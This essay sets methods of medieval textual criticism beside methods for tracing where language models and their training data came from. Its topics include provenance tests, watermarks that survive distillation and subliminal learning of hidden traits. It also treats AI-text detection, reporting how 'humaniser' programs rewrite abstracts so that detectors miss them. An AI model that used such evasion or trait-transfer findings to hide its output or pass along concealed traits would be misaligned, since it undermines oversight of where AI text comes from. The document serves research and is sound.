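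Jurczak's further explanation involves the difference between shared mistakes and shared correct readings. Suppose three copyists work separately from one exemplar. In a long text, it is almost certain that two of them will make the same mistake or that one will change a word the other two copy correctly. Either way, two copies agree against the third. An editor who accepts the best-supported group, however weak the support, will pair two of the copies and turn a three-way split into a two-way one. Editors can reduce this problem by requiring more agreements than chance would produce.

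Jurczak tested whether the variants printed in the editions supported the editors' top divisions in 14 texts from the first series. The variants supported the division in four texts, contradicted it in four and were inconclusive in six. In all four supported texts, the division separated a single manuscript from all the rest. The smaller families lower in the trees usually had much better support. An edition prints only a selection of variants, so the editors may have had evidence that they left out, but Bédier's suspicion about the tops of the trees was at least partly justified.

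### Editing from one good copy

Bédier's alternative was to choose one good manuscript, print it as it stands and correct only its glaring errors. If a work survived in several versions, an editor could publish a good copy of each. He argued that a text assembled from several manuscripts using an uncertain family tree matches no book that anyone ever read, whereas a medieval copyist at least produced a version for a real audience. Palumbo suggests that Bédier was influenced by his work editing medieval songs with musicologists, who printed each surviving melody separately and didn't try to reconstruct a lost original.

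The poem Bédier edited partly supports his doubts. Jurczak analysed 843 variants of the *Lai de l'Ombre* from Bédier's 1913 edition and found that they clearly show which manuscripts belong together. C and G share 176 departures from the printed text, D and E share 41, A and B share 38, and D, E and F share 24. But the variants don't show where the original joins this network. When A and B agree against the other five, either group could have the mistake. Counting departures from the printed text favours the view that the five are wrong, but only because Bédier printed the text of A. Counting departures from the majority reading leaves three possible starting points tied.

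The Italian scholar Gianfranco Contini replied that a critical edition is a working hypothesis, which an editor can replace when a better one appears. Bédier wasn't entirely consistent, since he used a two-branched tree that he considered true when he edited the *Song of Roland*. Printing one manuscript also keeps its copyist's plausible mistakes, which an editor can detect only by comparing it with other copies.

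Many scholars now use the tree to describe a text's history. *A digital perspective on the role of a stemma in material-philological transmission* (2025) cites Vàrvaro's view that Pasquali saw the stemma as a summary of that history, no longer as a tool for mechanically reconstructing an original. An editor who prints a single manuscript can still use such a summary to explain where that manuscript came from.

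### Trees that computers build

Nobody knows the true family tree of most medieval works, so researchers have created *artificial traditions*, in which volunteers copy a text by hand and the organisers record who copied from whom. The best known uses a Finnish text called Heinrichi and has 37 copies, which differ in 1,208 places. The University of Helsinki has published the copies, the true tree and a way to score reconstructions of it.

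Several of the methods come from evolutionary biology, which also infers descent from inherited changes. The table shows Jurczak's scores, where a higher score means a closer match to the true tree. A range means a method gave several equally good trees or its results varied from run to run.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Joins the most similar copies step by step (neighbour joining) | 67.9 |
| Gives more weight to variants that look like telling errors | 68.6 |
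| Looks for the tree that lets a program compress the texts most | 77.8–83.1 |
| Looks for the tree with the fewest changes (maximum parsimony) | 81.7 |
| Keeps the best-supported groups that fit into one tree (Jurczak's method) | 79.1–82.3 |
| Semstem, a program designed for manuscripts | 81.1–83.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, a language model | 83.3 (average of three runs) |

The better methods scored within a few points of one another, and none reproduced the true tree. Jurczak's method and maximum parsimony made largely the same errors, which suggests that much of the limit on accuracy comes from the variants rather than the choice of algorithm. These programs can't easily settle Bédier's question, since most of them split every branch in two by design.

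Jurczak gave the Heinrichi variants, with the names of the copies disguised, to 15 language models. Claude Fable 5.2 did about as well as the best programs, although its scores ranged from 77.3 to 84.3 over six runs. The other models that produced a tree scored 7 to 30 points below Jurczak's own method. The models' reasons were also unreliable. Jurczak checked 306 pieces of evidence that eight of the models cited for their groups. In 63% of cases, every copy the model named had the reading, but in only 41% did the reading belong to that group and no other copy. This limits the use of even an accurate tree, because an editor has to defend each branch with evidence that readers can check.

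Language models may be more helpful with the smaller task of sorting variants by type. Jurczak's method gives every variant the same weight, so a change of spelling counts as much as a missing sentence. To weight them differently, someone has to sort them first, and there can be a great many. The University of Melbourne's *Scientific tools are tracing the evolution of ancient biblical manuscripts* mentions an estimate of half a million variants for the New Testament alone. The software tool Rdgai has a language model classify the changes from one reading to another in a digital edition, which scholars would otherwise do by hand for many thousands of changes. Someone can check each label against the two readings, which is much easier than checking a whole tree.

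## Can shared mistakes show where a model's training text came from?

Developers seldom publish their training text, so outsiders usually have to infer what a model learned from by studying its output. A mistake that two models share can be a clue, as it can be with two manuscripts. But models can come to share a mistake in more ways than copyists can, and some of the best evidence comes from traces that don't look like mistakes.

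### A nonsense phrase with two possible origins

In 2022 a Russian chemist who looks for fraudulent research found the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper on water treatment. "Vegetative" describes growing cells or plants, and no such microscopy exists. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that the phrase had already got past reviewers and editors at several journals. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) counted 22 papers that contain it and then looked for it in language models.

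An editor could work through the evidence like this:

1. Find the correct reading. One journal corrected the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique. The publisher Elsevier first defended it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper in question was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction. Editors of manuscripts have defended copyists' slips in much the same way, as harder readings.
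2. Ask how the mistake could arise. A 1959 paper on bacteria has two columns, and "vegetative" stands directly opposite "electron microscopy". A program that reads straight across the page would join them. But in Farsi, the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so a translator could also produce the phrase.
3. See which explanation fits the papers. The translation slip explains why the phrase appears where "scanning" belongs, and why most of the papers have authors from Iran. The column error explains neither.
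4. Check the dates. Two papers used the phrase in 2017 and 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so GPT-3 can't have supplied it to them.
5. See which models have it. Given snippets of the original papers, GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not.

Snoswell and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, which the developers of GPT-2 and BERT had not used. This is plausible, but the difference in training text may not be the whole explanation. GPT-3 also has more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, so it can retain rarer phrases.

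It is also unclear which mistake GPT-3 learned from. Snoswell and colleagues think the scanning error and the translation error produced the phrase independently, which would make it an independent identical error. The translation error alone could explain the phrase in both the papers and the models, since GPT-3 may have been trained on the 2017 and 2019 papers. A model that also ran together other lines from the two columns of the 1959 page would be better evidence for the scanning error.

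Later papers are even harder to explain. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, suggested that a model picked up the phrase from the scan and that a network of fraudsters then reused the model's text. This could be true of some papers from the 2020s, but in others the phrase may have come from an earlier paper or a repeat of the translation error.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, from the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic, also produce the phrase. The shared mistake suggests that both models were trained on some of the same pages, but it doesn't suggest that one was trained on the other's output. The phrase is also hard to remove from training data, because a filter that deletes every page containing it would delete the articles that explain the mistake.

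External evidence can show more directly how bad text gets into training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps web crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense. Common Crawl captured 53 pages from one such maze across four crawls in 2025. A search of two of those crawls, which hold 36 of the pages, found one page in FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl. Its capture time matched Common Crawl's record to the second. One sentence on the page places the Red Sox and the Dutch "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", but FineWeb's language filter rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence. The matching time connects two particular copies, as the speck of straw in the Euripides manuscript does, but it doesn't show that any model learned the nonsense.

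### Favourite words and mistaken names

Sam Paech, a developer who tests how well language models write, builds family trees of models from the words and phrases that each one uses far more often than people do. Paech enters these into a program that biologists use to work out how species are related. In 2025, Paech used this kind of evidence to suggest that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had switched from training on text by OpenAI's models to training on text by Google's.

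Comparing each model with human writing is a sensible start, because ordinary words used at ordinary rates are not evidence of descent. Overused words are closer to shared errors, but each one is weak evidence, like a spelling that many copyists would use. Companies train chatbots on the preferences of human raters, and if raters at two companies like the same flourishes, both models may overuse them. Later training can also change which words a model overuses. The program will draw a tree from any set of lists, whether or not the models' relationships form one.

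A model giving another model's name as its own seems to be much stronger evidence that it was trained on the other model's output, but the name could also have come from web pages. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, sometimes said that it was ChatGPT. DeepSeek may have trained it on ChatGPT's answers. But people had been posting their conversations with ChatGPT online for two years, so any training text drawn from recent web pages would have included many examples of a chatbot calling itself ChatGPT.

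Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model deliberately trained on ChatGPT's answers would mistakenly call itself ChatGPT half the time, and a model trained only on web text would do so a fifth of the time. Seeing the mistake would then multiply the odds of deliberate training by 2.5. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of deliberate training would rise from 50% to about 71%, which is far from proof. The absence of the mistake would prove even less, since a developer who trains on another model's answers can easily delete every sentence that contains that model's name.

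### The same wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests make it easier to count shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both answered a question wrongly.

One set of results covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. The other set covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices, and every pair agreed more often than chance predicts.

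Some of this agreement is due to shared descent. When two of Meta's Llama models, one of which also accepts images, both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. The closest agreement was between Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and they chose different wrong answers on only about four of these. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models, but such close agreement is hard to explain without a common parent model or a mix-up in the records.

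For ordinary pairs of models, accuracy can matter more than origin. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts how often two models share a wrong answer. In the 71-model set, it gives 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies and 62% if they come from the same company. It gives about 74% for two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average. Origin mattered more in the 349-model set, presumably because it consists of open models, many of which are modified versions of one another. In that set, a shared company and architecture added about 14 points, and high accuracy added about 5.

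Good models from rival companies could agree for reasons other than descent. They may have been trained on the same false statement from the web. They may also have made the same error independently, since test writers choose wrong options that look plausible. And if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree because they are right. Their agreement is then no evidence of a common source, just as it isn't when manuscript copies share a correct reading.

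The strength of the evidence therefore depends on what we compare it with. Suppose two accurate models from different companies get the same 100 questions wrong and choose the same wrong answer on 75 of them. Models that picked wrong answers at random would agree on about 33, so by that comparison the evidence for a connection is overwhelming. But two accurate, unrelated models would agree on about 74, so 75 agreements are no evidence of a connection.

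Shared errors also bias the scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

### A baseline of unrelated models

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test around such a comparison. They wanted to know whether someone had made a model by taking an existing one and training it further, which is much cheaper than starting from nothing. Their test needs only the models' answers:

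1. Choose short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to".
2. Ask the suspect model and its possible parent for the next token after each prompt, and count how often they agree.
3. Do the same with the suspect and a set of *control models*, which are known not to be its parents.
4. Conclude that the suspect derives from the possible parent only if they agree significantly more often than the suspect does with every control.

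Each added control gives the test another chance of a fluke, so it uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence. With three controls, the smallest *p-value* (the probability of a result at least that strong arising by chance alone) must be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2 and the largest at most 0.05.

Suppose the suspect agrees with its possible parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts, and with three controls on 400, 430 and 480. The p-value for the closest control is about 0.04, and the others are far smaller, so the test indicates descent. If the closest control had agreed on 505 prompts, the p-value would be about 0.25 and the test would not indicate descent.

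Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two benchmarks, a small one with 10 base models and 100 derived ones, and a larger one with 57 base models and 383 derived ones. In the table, *precision* is the share of the test's positive findings that were correct, and *recall* is the share of derived models whose parent the test found.

| Prompts per model | Small benchmark: precision | Small benchmark: recall | Larger benchmark: precision | Larger benchmark: recall |
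|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts identifies more true parent models, but also more false ones, because with enough prompts the test picks up slight resemblances between models that only learned from similar text. Spelling habits shared by scribes can mislead manuscript editors in the same way.

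The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on the small benchmark and below 10% on the larger one, which included specialised models for medicine and programming. If the controls are all general models, two unrelated medical models will look like parent and child.

Nikolić and colleagues got about the same accuracy with 500 prompts as with 3,000 by picking the prompts on which the base models disagreed most. Maas similarly told editors to rely on mistakes that two copyists were unlikely to make separately.

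Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, showed how such a test can fail. They compared Pythia 1.4B, an open research model, with several other models on passages from the Pile, the text collection it was trained on. The table shows how often each model gave the same next token as Pythia 1.4B.

| Model compared with Pythia 1.4B | Derived from it? | Same next token |
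|---|---|---|
| One further-trained version | Yes | 82% |
| A Pythia model trained separately on nearly the same text | No | 80% |
| Another further-trained version | Yes | 77% |
| The closest unrelated model from another developer | No | 65% |

The separately trained model resembled Pythia 1.4B more closely than one of Pythia's actual descendants did. Nikolić and colleagues' method would have classified it as a descendant, with a p-value of about 0.00001. A p-value that small rules out a fluke in the choice of prompts, but shared training text could still explain the resemblance. Testing with passages from that shared text makes it especially hard to tell descendants from separately trained models. A control model trained on similar text would probably have prevented the mistake.

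### Reading the order of training

Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test avoids this problem by looking for the order in which the model saw its text, which is unique to one training run. They named it after the *palimpsest*, a parchment scraped and written on again, with the old writing still faintly visible. Models remember recent text better than earlier text, but the earlier text leaves traces too.

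Developers usually shuffle their training text at random and can keep a record of the order. To test a suspect model, the developer measures the probability it assigns to each passage in a sample and checks whether passages later in the order tend to get higher probabilities. Two models trained separately on the same text would not be expected to share the order, so the test can distinguish a model derived from the developer's model from one that only shares its training text.

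Five passages can come in 120 orders, so an unrelated model that ranks them by probability will match the true order by luck one time in 120, whatever the passages are about. This is how the test controls false positives. With a million passages, the test can detect even a very weak correlation between probability and order. For an unrelated model, that correlation would typically differ from zero by about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten times the usual chance variation. Kuditipudi and colleagues measured correlations between 0.001 and 0.1.

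They also subtracted an unrelated model's probabilities, because some passages are easier to predict than others. With this correction, they needed about a tenth as much text.

They tested 41 models that other developers had made by training Pythia and OLMo models further. For all but six, the p-value was about one in 100 million or lower. The three models that the test most clearly failed to trace had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also exposed a mislabelled Pythia model. Its documentation lists a version of the Pile without duplicates, but its probabilities follow the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

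The main limitation is that the test requires knowing the order of the training text, and most companies don't publish their training data. A company could still run the test privately, or release the order of one harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

Testing a piece of writing is much harder when the model itself is unavailable. One method counted phrases that the writing shared with earlier and later parts of the training text, and it needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another retrained copies of the last part of the developer's model on reshuffled text and checked whether the original gave the writing a higher probability than the copies did. With very small models, this worked on 320 tokens, but it failed once the suspect model had trained further on 1% as many documents as the original run.

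### Marks that survive training

The tests described so far check whether a model started from another model's parameters. A developer can also collect another model's answers and use them as training text, which is called *distillation*. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had done this with Claude. It cited as evidence more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Account records can show who collected the answers, but not how they used them.

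A *watermark* can supply evidence in the text itself. In one common kind, the program uses a secret key and the last two tokens to pick a random quarter of the vocabulary, called the green tokens. It raises their scores slightly before picking the next token, and repeats this for every token. The text reads normally, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens, which make up about 25% of unmarked text and a larger share of marked text.

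Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested whether a model trained on watermarked text would pick up the watermark. They had a Llama 2 model write about 14 million tokens of instructions and answers, some of them watermarked, and trained another Llama model on the mixture. If the second model had seen a pair of tokens followed by a "green" token, one the watermark favors, it should have become slightly more likely to write that green token after the same pair.

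This trace is faint and exists only after pairs of tokens that occurred in the marked text. Sander and colleagues therefore gave the model more marked text and checked which token it would have written next at each point. Even when only 5% of the training text was marked, the p-value was below 0.00001.

Repetition could make such a test unreliable. Suppose that 27% of 10,000 tokens are green, instead of the expected 25%. The chance of such an excess is about two in a million if these are 10,000 different cases, but about 7% if they are 1,000 cases that each occur ten times. Sander and colleagues therefore counted each combination of tokens only once. They also ignored any pair that had already occurred in the text they were feeding in, since the model could have copied what followed it there.

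Later studies found similar traces with other marks. *TextSeal* (2026) tested three watermarks on models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, and all three remained clearly detectable. Training on the watermarked text helped the models about as much as training on unmarked text. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the detector flagged 79% to 81% of texts from two models trained on marked output, compared with about 1.4% of texts from otherwise similar models trained on unmarked output.

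Detection is harder when the investigator can see only a model's finished answers. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test for this case. It works as follows:

1. Collect answers from the suspect model.
2. Collect answers from the original model, marked with the real key and with many decoy keys that nobody has used in public.
3. Take a small, unmarked model and work out how its parameters would have to change to make each set of answers more likely.
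4. Remove the kinds of change that answers from unmarked models also call for.
5. Rank the keys by how closely the remaining change matches the one for the suspect.

The real key has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first among 1,000 keys by luck. At this false alarm rate, the test detected 79% of the trained models when the watermark at each point depended on one previous token, while an older method detected 29%. When the watermark depended on three previous tokens, the test detected 45% and the older method 1.3%. Further training on unmarked text can weaken the signal in the answers, but the signal remains in the parameters.

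These tests may soon matter outside the laboratory. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, any Claude model launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 can mark its output. Any scholar can check a copyist's error, but only someone with the key can look for the mark.

A watermark is better evidence of which model wrote the training text than of how a company obtained it. People post chatbot answers online, and workers hired to write training examples sometimes use chatbots. A company could therefore train on watermarked text without ever querying the model that produced it.

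### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Editors can point to a shared mistake on the page, but in *subliminal learning* a model picks up a trait from training text that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues introduced the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experimental design. For example, researchers tell one model that it is obsessed with cats, have it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982, and then train a second model on the numbers it produces. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes replies with something like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

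Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a smaller Qwen model, and other researchers found it in a Gemma model. It didn't appear when the two models had different base models. A trait that passes this way is therefore evidence that one model trained on the other's output and that the two are related.

The title of the 2026 paper is a warning against generalising too far. LoRA reduces the resources needed for training by adding a small set of new parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If the effect depends on LoRA, models trained in other ways may not pick up traits like this. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains models for its customers, so researchers can test the explanation properly only on open models.

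A model can pick up a mark from another model without training on any of its text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), an evaluator only scored a student model's answers, with a hidden preference for certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem. The student adopted the preference, which was still detectable after more training.

### Why a family tree may be the wrong shape

A stemma gives each copy one parent, but language models train on text from a huge number of sources, so contamination is normal. Editors can sometimes analyze a contaminated manuscript one section at a time, but a model can't be divided this way because every training passage adjusts the same parameters.

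Suppose a new model trains on human writing mixed with text from two older models, A and B, with three times as much from A. Each older model has 40 pet phrases. The new model picks up 24 of A's and 8 of B's, while unrelated models typically share about 4. A tree would put the new model next to A and leave out its connection to B, even though it shares twice as many phrases with B as unrelated models typically share.

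Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) criticise tests that look for a single parent model. Their method, described in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, returns a set of likely ancestors. It checks whether any candidate is unusually close to the suspect model. If so, it adds the closest one to the set and repeats the check on the rest, until no remaining candidate stands out. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average.

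But the ancestors in this experiment were a parent and a grandparent in one line of descent, such as a base model and an intermediate version of it. The result doesn't show that the method can tell two unrelated parents apart, or find a model whose output made up a few per cent of the training text.

Agreement between models also doesn't show which one learned from the other. If two models share 75% of their wrong answers, the figure is the same whichever came first. Release dates sometimes settle the order, but a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Training order and watermarks are better evidence because a training order is specific to one training run and a watermark key to one developer. If several companies watermark their models' output, a model trained on recent web pages could test positive for several keys, which a tree with one parent per model could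 not show.

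## How can distortions introduced by models be found and undone?

An editor can compare an altered text with its source if the source survives. If it doesn't, a large collection of texts may still show shifts in wording that no single text would reveal. An editor with only one text must judge it by its own wording, which is much weaker evidence.

### When the source survives

Comparison is the most reliable method because it doesn't depend on how plausible a reading looks. The eleventh-century Byzantine writer Michael Psellos quotes a proverb that a modern editor printed as "there is sun after clouds". Logion, the error-finding software of Cowen-Breen and colleagues, flagged part of the Greek. The manuscript has *hēdy* ("sweet") there, which the editor had misread, so the proverb is "sun after clouds is sweet".

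For *An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek* (2024), Brooks, Haubold and colleagues had a specialist check 1,000 suspicious words in Psellos's works. The specialist confirmed 42 digitisation errors by checking the printed editions and 114 errors in the editions by checking the manuscripts. The specialist also identified 61 probable copyists' errors, but only by reasoning about the Greek, and Brooks and colleagues call these judgements preliminary.

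Word-by-word comparison works for a transcription, but a paraphrase differs from its source almost everywhere, so a reader has to compare the content instead. The rewriting experiments suggest checking names, numbers, hedges such as "may", and phrases that identify who did something.

Some collections are too large to compare in full with the page images, but people could check a random sample. According to *Stoicheia* (2026), which presents models for restoring ancient Greek, a language model had corrected the scanning errors in about 271 million of the 361 million words used for training. If 50 of 10,000 words sampled from those 271 million were wrong, about 1.4 million would be wrong in total, give or take 0.4 million. Errors outside the sample would still need to be found and corrected.

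### Shifts across many texts

Scientists rarely publish the drafts they give to a chatbot, so outsiders usually can't compare them with the finished papers. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for signs of chatbot use in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They borrowed the idea of excess deaths, which researchers used to measure the toll of the COVID-19 pandemic.

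"Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary" calculates the share of abstracts that contained each word in 2021 and 2022, extends that trend to 2024 and compares the result with the actual share. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that language models had processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. Earlier jumps in word use came from new subjects, such as "ebola" in 2015, but almost all the excess words of 2024 were stylistic.

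Groups of words give higher estimates than single words, because an abstract counts if it contains any word in the group. The share of abstracts containing at least one of 291 rarer style words was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected, and for another group of ten common style words it was 13.4 points higher. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two figures and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of these words.

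Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tried to estimate more closely the share of abstracts that models had processed. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with the 33% expected without models. So of every 100 abstracts, 67 would have lacked the word, and 17 of those gained it. Even if models always added "these", they must have processed at least 17/67, or 25%, of the abstracts, assuming that authors who would have used the word anyway were as likely to use a model as the others.

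They then looked for a group of words broad enough that nearly every model-edited text would contain at least one. The table shows the estimated share of papers with signs of model use.

| Part of the paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Methods | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% |
| Discussion | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% |
| Main text as a whole | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

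The last row is the highest because one edited section is enough for a paper to count. It doesn't mean that models wrote 89% of the text.

In a simulation, this method recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points. But the simulation used known word frequencies for human writing, whereas a real estimate depends on a guess about how people would have written in 2025 without chatbots. That guess gets less certain every year. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that words such as "delve" and "meticulous" are entering spontaneous speech, so some authors may now use them without a model's help. Other authors avoid them because they have become known as signs of AI.

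Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, checked the approach on years before ChatGPT, when the correct answer is zero, and found a false excess of at most 2.9 percentage points. For Korean abstracts from 2026, the estimated minimum was 16% based on single words and 33% based on a group of words, while Holzwarth and colleagues' method gave 72%. The change is therefore real, but its estimated size depends heavily on the method.

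The Korean data also show which words are being lost. A plain verb meaning "look into" fell to a quarter of its expected frequency, while a more formal one meaning "suggest" appeared in 21% of abstracts instead of the expected 5%.

Excess vocabulary is weak evidence about any one text. "Delves" is a partial exception, since about 27 of every 28 abstracts that contained it in 2024 were beyond the expected number, but few abstracts contain it. The method also cannot recover what an author wrote before a model edited the text.

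### What detectors measure

A detector estimates from the wording whether a model wrote a text. Developers usually train one on examples of human and machine writing, and they can also use its scores to help weight training data. The evidence is purely stylistic unless the text has a watermark and the detector has the key.

General chatbots can now recognise AI-written text too. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots a document and asked who wrote it. Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each recognised 97% of the entirely AI-written texts. Of 9,687 documents by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works at Pangram. The team counted false alarms only on English documents that it trusted were written by people. The chatbots did worse on human texts that a model had rewritten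 or polished, and the best recognised about 81% of these in a smaller sample.

*Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, made no errors on 200 human and 200 AI texts. With only 200 human texts, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The human texts also came from a public benchmark, which the detectors' developers may have used.

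In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested the same two companies' detectors on 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots. They had Gemini 3 Flash improve the abstracts and write new ones from the full articles. They then ran the results through a "humaniser", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors.

| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
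|---|---|---|
| The author's original | 0% | 0% |
| Improved by the model | 64% | 38% |
| Written by the model from the article | 97% | 84% |
| Model versions after the humaniser | 1.5% | 4% |

A flag is therefore strong evidence that a model shaped the wording, but the absence of one is weak evidence that it didn't. GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts but missed 62% of the improved versions, so the lack of a flag multiplies the odds that a model didn't improve an abstract by only about 1.6. If the improved versions have also been run through a humaniser, the lack of a flag barely changes the odds.

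Texts that mix human and AI writing are also hard to classify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false alarms on essays from before ChatGPT, but many more when the label "mixed" counts as a sign of AI. In a test described in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram classified identical sentences differently when the surrounding text changed. It also classified an article as 93% human, although many of its passages are openly credited to ChatGPT.

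Even a perfect detector of model-generated text would only identify who wrote the words. It wouldn't show that a model had changed "may be" to "is". It would also probably miss a model's errors in transcribing an old book, because nearly all the wording would still be the author's.

### Searching a text for wrong words

Logion searches for individual wrong words. It hides one word at a time and uses a model trained on premodern Greek to estimate how likely each possible word is in that place, given the words on both sides. It then calculates a score:

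**score = probability of the likeliest similar word / probability of the word in the text**

In the tests described here, "similar" means differing by one letter. Suppose a text says that a fox "bumps over the dog", and the model gives "jumps" a probability of 0.6 and "bumps" 0.0001. The score is 6,000, so "bumps" goes near the top of a list for a specialist to check.

Dividing by the probability of a similar word keeps most rare words from being mistaken for errors. An unusual technical term may be very unlikely, but its score stays low if no likely word is one letter away. Cowen-Breen and colleagues tested this by changing one letter in each of 615 paragraphs, always producing another real word. The altered word had the highest score in its paragraph 90.5% of the time, while it was the least likely word 59.7% of the time.

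Real errors are harder to find. Brooks and colleagues' specialist checked the 1,000 highest-scoring words in part of Psellos's works. After more than 100 hours, the specialist had identified 217 errors and 546 correct words, and remained undecided about the other 237. Brooks and colleagues then tried several other methods. The best of these ranked an error as more suspicious than a correct word 71% of the time for errors in printed editions, but only 59% of the time for copyists' errors. Guessing would give 50%.

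The main danger is mistaking a rare word for a copying error because it resembles a common one. Suppose an author wrote that a baker carried "a maund of loaves", using an old word for a basket. If the model gives "mound" a probability of 0.02 and "maund" 0.00001, the score is 2,000, and "maund" looks like an obvious error.

The harder-reading rule corrects for this by taking the copyists into account. Suppose a copyist would keep "maund" nearly every time, and would change "mound" to "maund" with probability 0.0005. The odds that the author wrote "mound" rather than "maund" are then 0.02 × 0.0005 to 0.00001 × 1, or 1 to 1. The two words are equally likely to be original, even though the score of 2,000 made "maund" look almost certainly wrong. An editor who accepted every suggestion with a high score would trivialise the text, as some copyists did.

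Logion finds errors that make a text less probable, but Cowen-Breen and colleagues point out that a copyist's change can also make a text more probable than the original. Many of the changes that language models introduce are of this kind, called trivialisation. When Qwen modernised "imploy" to "employ", it produced a word that a test like Logion's would be unlikely to flag.

### Correcting whole sentences

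Logion's score applies to one word at a time, so it is poorly suited to errors that rearrange or drop several words. *Philo-L1* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a Latin model that reads a whole damaged sentence and writes a corrected one. Ferrara trained it on nearly 4.8 million pairs of damaged and correct sentences. A program added the damage by imitating nine kinds of copying error, including misread letters, doublings and eye-skip.

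The model exactly restored 74% of about 268,000 test sentences. It did best on repetitions that a copyist had written only once (77%) and worst on eye-skip (70%). In one example, a manuscript of Virgil has the meaningless *greber*, which the model corrected to *creber* ("frequent").

These figures probably overstate how well the model would do on real manuscripts. Ferrara acknowledges that real errors can be more complex than the artificial ones. The 70% for eye-skip is also suspiciously high, because restoring a missing phrase exactly from context is very hard. The program made all 5.3 million pairs from a single digital library, so many test sentences probably also occurred in training with different damage. The model could then have memorized the missing words, and it may have memorized the line of Virgil too. The tests also measured only repairs to damaged sentences, not how often the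 model would change a correct one.

Ferrara also compared Philo-L1 with an older model, Latin BERT, on errors that affect single words. Philo-L1 got 78% right and Latin BERT 0.5%. But Latin BERT was given only a blank in place of the damaged word, so it couldn't use the surviving letters. *Latin BERT* (2020) reports a different test, in which the model's first suggestion matched the editor's correction in 33% of 2,205 cases.

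### Rebuilding a text from several copies

An editor who has several copies of a text can often recover more of the original than an editor who has only one. *Simulating Complex Immediate Textual Variation with Large Language Models* (Aguilar-Canto, Espinosa-Juárez and Calvo, 2025) tested this with models as copyists. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 100 short news items, and six other models paraphrased them. In a second test, three of the six slanted the news negatively and the other three positively.

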